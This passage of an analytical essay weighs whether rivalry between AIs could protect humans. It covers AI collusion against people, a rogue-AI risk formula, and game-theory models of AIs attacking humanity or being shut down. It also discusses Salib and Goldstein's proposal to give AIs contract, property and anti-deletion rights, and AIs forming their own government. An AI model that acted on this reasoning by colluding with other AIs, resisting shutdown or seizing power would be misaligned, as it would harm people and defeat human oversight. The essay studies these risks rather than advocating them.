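AIs with different aims might still agree to leave people out, for the reasons given in the section on collusion. One LessWrong commenter saw a warning in history. European powers fought one another constantly but divided much of Africa, Asia and the Americas among themselves with comparatively little fighting over the division. The commenter imagined an adviser telling a Native American people to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the balance of power that protects the Europeans from each other. That advice would have been disastrous. European powers sometimes needed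 local allies, but often dropped them when they made peace with each other.

This directly answers the example of small states and superpowers, since both cases involve strong rivals and a weaker third party. One important difference is whether the strong do better by buying what they want or by taking it. A superpower that wants a small state's vote or the use of a port usually does better by paying. The colonial powers wanted land and labour, and could seize both at a cost they were willing to bear.

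Rivalry between stronger powers has sometimes helped a weaker one. Siam stayed independent partly because Britain and France each preferred a buffer between their colonies, although it gave up territory to both. But Siam's rulers could still inflict losses on an invader and hold a border. People who want to play AIs off against each other would also need some strength of their own.

The AIs might restrain one another effectively without helping people. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes a possible world in which AIs deal with each other through voluntary cooperation and checks and balances, but treat people as an unchecked government would. Bayesian Investor expects an outcome between this and a world in which people share those protections, and calls the uncertainty "fairly scary".

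### Is it easier to attack or to defend?

Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* discusses the hope of "AI checks and balances", in which AIs could criticise, supervise and even rewrite one another. This arrangement might be safe even if no single AI would be. If one of them attacks people anyway, the others have to be able to stop it.

Suppose each of two different AIs independently has a probability *p* of going rogue, and a loyal AI stops a rogue one with probability *q*. If both go rogue, assume a disaster. The total risk is

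$$p^2+2p(1-p)(1-q)$$

Two copies of one AI would both go rogue or both stay loyal, so their risk is *p*, the chance that a single AI goes rogue. Two rival AIs are safer than the copies if *q*, the chance that a loyal AI's defence against a rogue one succeeds, is greater than a half, whatever the value of *p*. If *p* is 20 per cent, the rivals' risk is about 7 per cent when defence succeeds nine times in ten, and about 33 per cent when it succeeds one time in ten. If the rivals share a flaw that makes both go rogue, they are no safer than the copies.

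The value of *q* probably varies with the kind of attack. A small group could release an engineered virus in a day, while vaccinating everyone against it would take months. In software, a defender who finds a weakness first can repair it before anyone uses it, but an attacker needs to find only one that the defender missed. Unlike a rogue AI, a loyal one also has to obey the law, wait for approval and avoid harming bystanders.

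One way to raise *q* before the strongest AIs exist is Drexler's plan to have AIs with narrow abilities design and test defences. The defenders might, for example, build up vaccine factories, repair vital software and restrict what a later attacker could obtain.

A reader agreed that narrow AIs could do this work but doubted that anyone would assemble them in time. The reader guessed that it would take at least 100 times the resources going into general AI, and expected less careful researchers to build a general system first. Prepared defences also work best against attacks that somebody has thought of. Even so, preparing them is the most useful thing people could do to benefit from rivalry between AIs, because better defences help whichever AI turns out to be loyal and make people harder to ignore.

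### Trade as a reason not to attack

AIs would have less reason to attack if they could get what they want by trading. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law should let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as it already lets companies do. They propose this to protect people, and their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs can suffer.

They begin with a game in which AIs and humanity can each attack or ignore the other. For people, an attack means shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. For AIs, it means anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals. The AIs' payoff comes first:

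| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Threatening to punish the AIs doesn't help, since they already expect people to shut them down.

The payoffs are based on the assumption that attack has the advantage over defence. If Drexler's preparations cut the value of a surprise attack from 5,000 to 2,500, a side that expected the other not to attack would do better not to attack either. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds the same condition in a similar game, where peace can last only if the AI expects to gain less from confrontation than from avoiding it.

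A right not to be deleted can reassure an AI, but the result is fragile because the right only moves value from one side to the other. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the right gives an obedient AI 1,500 and leaves people with 3,500, and neither side gains by changing its behaviour. But if a surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people have only 3,999 to share with an obedient AI. The AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obedience, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone, so no division satisfies both.

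Contracts can make both humans and AIs better off. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computer time to use as it likes. A court can enforce a deal of that size, but if an AI broke a promise not to overthrow humanity, no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein assume that each trade earns each side 3 points. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001 points, more than it could have gained by attacking, and the total grows with every further trade.

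That total depends on trade continuing. Salib and Goldstein set aside discounting, which means valuing later gains less, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade carries a 0.1 per cent chance that trading will then end for good, the expected total is 3/0.001, or 3,000, however many further trades are possible. For the total to exceed 5,000, the chance would have to be below 0.06 per cent or the trades would have to be bigger. The argument therefore depends on an AI expecting a great deal of valuable future trade with people, rather than a particular number of deals.

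Trust remains a problem even then, because the best response to an attack is still to attack. If *W* is the total value of peaceful trade, a side should trade only if it thinks the other will do so with a probability above

$$\frac{1000}{W-4000}$$

Each side must be 99.9 per cent sure that the other will keep the peace when *W* is 5,001, but only 10 per cent sure when *W* is 14,000. Contract rights therefore make peace possible, but likely only if trade is worth much more than conquest.

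Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. Neither case involved a side that was rapidly becoming more powerful than the other, as AIs might.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein treats such shifts in power as one of the main reasons bargains between AIs and people might fail. Suppose they are dividing resources worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war. If the AIs have a 30 per cent chance of winning, they can expect 20 from a war and people can expect 60, so both prefer any settlement that gives the AIs between 20 and 40. But if everyone knows that the AIs' chance will soon be 80 per cent, the AIs will then be able to demand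 at least 70. People who expect the AIs to reopen the settlement would rather fight now for an expected 60 than wait and keep at most 30. Goldstein also warns that the two sides may disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure. He recommends capping increases in those capabilities.

Salib and Goldstein model all AIs as one player, so their argument does not involve rivalry. They also find it plausible that the first AI able to do most human work would discourage investment in others, which is hard to reconcile with their case that AI is not a natural monopoly. Their proposal to let AIs own property could still strengthen the argument for rivalry. Under present law, an AI's owner can confiscate anything the AI earns, so a promise to reward it for exposing a rival is worth little. An AI with property rights could keep the reward, and it would also have something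 to lose if a court fined it.

### Who would own everything?

When Goldstein presented an early version of the article online, a reader asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own nearly everything. He and Salib answered that people could still trade with AIs that were better at every task, because trade depends on *comparative* advantage. Salib's example was an AI with limited computing power whose goal is to find prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers, but it might instead use that computing power to find primes and pay people to do the maintenance.

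Suppose the AI can use an hour on one of its computers either to find 1,000 primes or to maintain ten servers. It then gives up 100 primes for each server it maintains. A person who can maintain only one server an hour is a tenth as productive, but the AI still gains by hiring that person for an hour if it gives up fewer than 100 primes to provide something in return. It could offer a vaccine that people value highly and that it can make with almost no resources.

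The reader replied that AIs, unlike human employers, can manufacture new workers. This is a serious objection because comparative advantage implies that both sides can gain from a trade, but not that a person can live on the wage. If the land and energy that support one person could run machines that maintain five servers an hour, the AI would pay more for them than the person could earn. Salib accepted that a lot depends on which resource is scarce. If covering the Earth in solar panels were by far the cheapest way to power more computers, he wrote, "we may be doomed".

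He also argued that a small share of a vast economy could still make people rich. If the economy grew a thousandfold and AIs owned 99 per cent of it, people would have ten times as much as they have now. But their leverage depends on their share of all resources, and people with 1 per cent could rarely decide a contest between AIs. They would also keep their wealth only as long as the AIs respected their property. The reader suggested capping how much an AI may own and denying automatic rights to its copies, which would help as long as people could enforce those rules.

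*Against Coercion* (2026) would go further and give each AI inalienable ownership of its weights and the computers it needs to exist. People would give up much of what they have to bargain with, and a guardian AI that shuts off other AIs would presumably violate this ownership right. *Against Coercion* argues that AIs would remain loyal to the arrangement partly because it would protect them from one another.

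That is the best reason to expect strong AIs to keep a legal system they could overthrow, but it doesn't explain why they would keep people in it. Goldstein describes how AIs might create their own government, starting with strikes and shared research and later adding AI police forces and taxes. Such a government could protect AIs from their rivals without protecting humans.

People can insist on being included only while they can still inflict serious losses in a conflict. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs that could not reliably overpower humanity, though they expect some of these AIs to seem extraordinarily powerful. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) warns that people will be unable to enforce any balance once AIs surpass human capabilities. Goldstein similarly excludes AIs that are dramatically stronger than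 people, because models of war and bargaining do not apply to such unequal conflicts, as when humans step on anthills.
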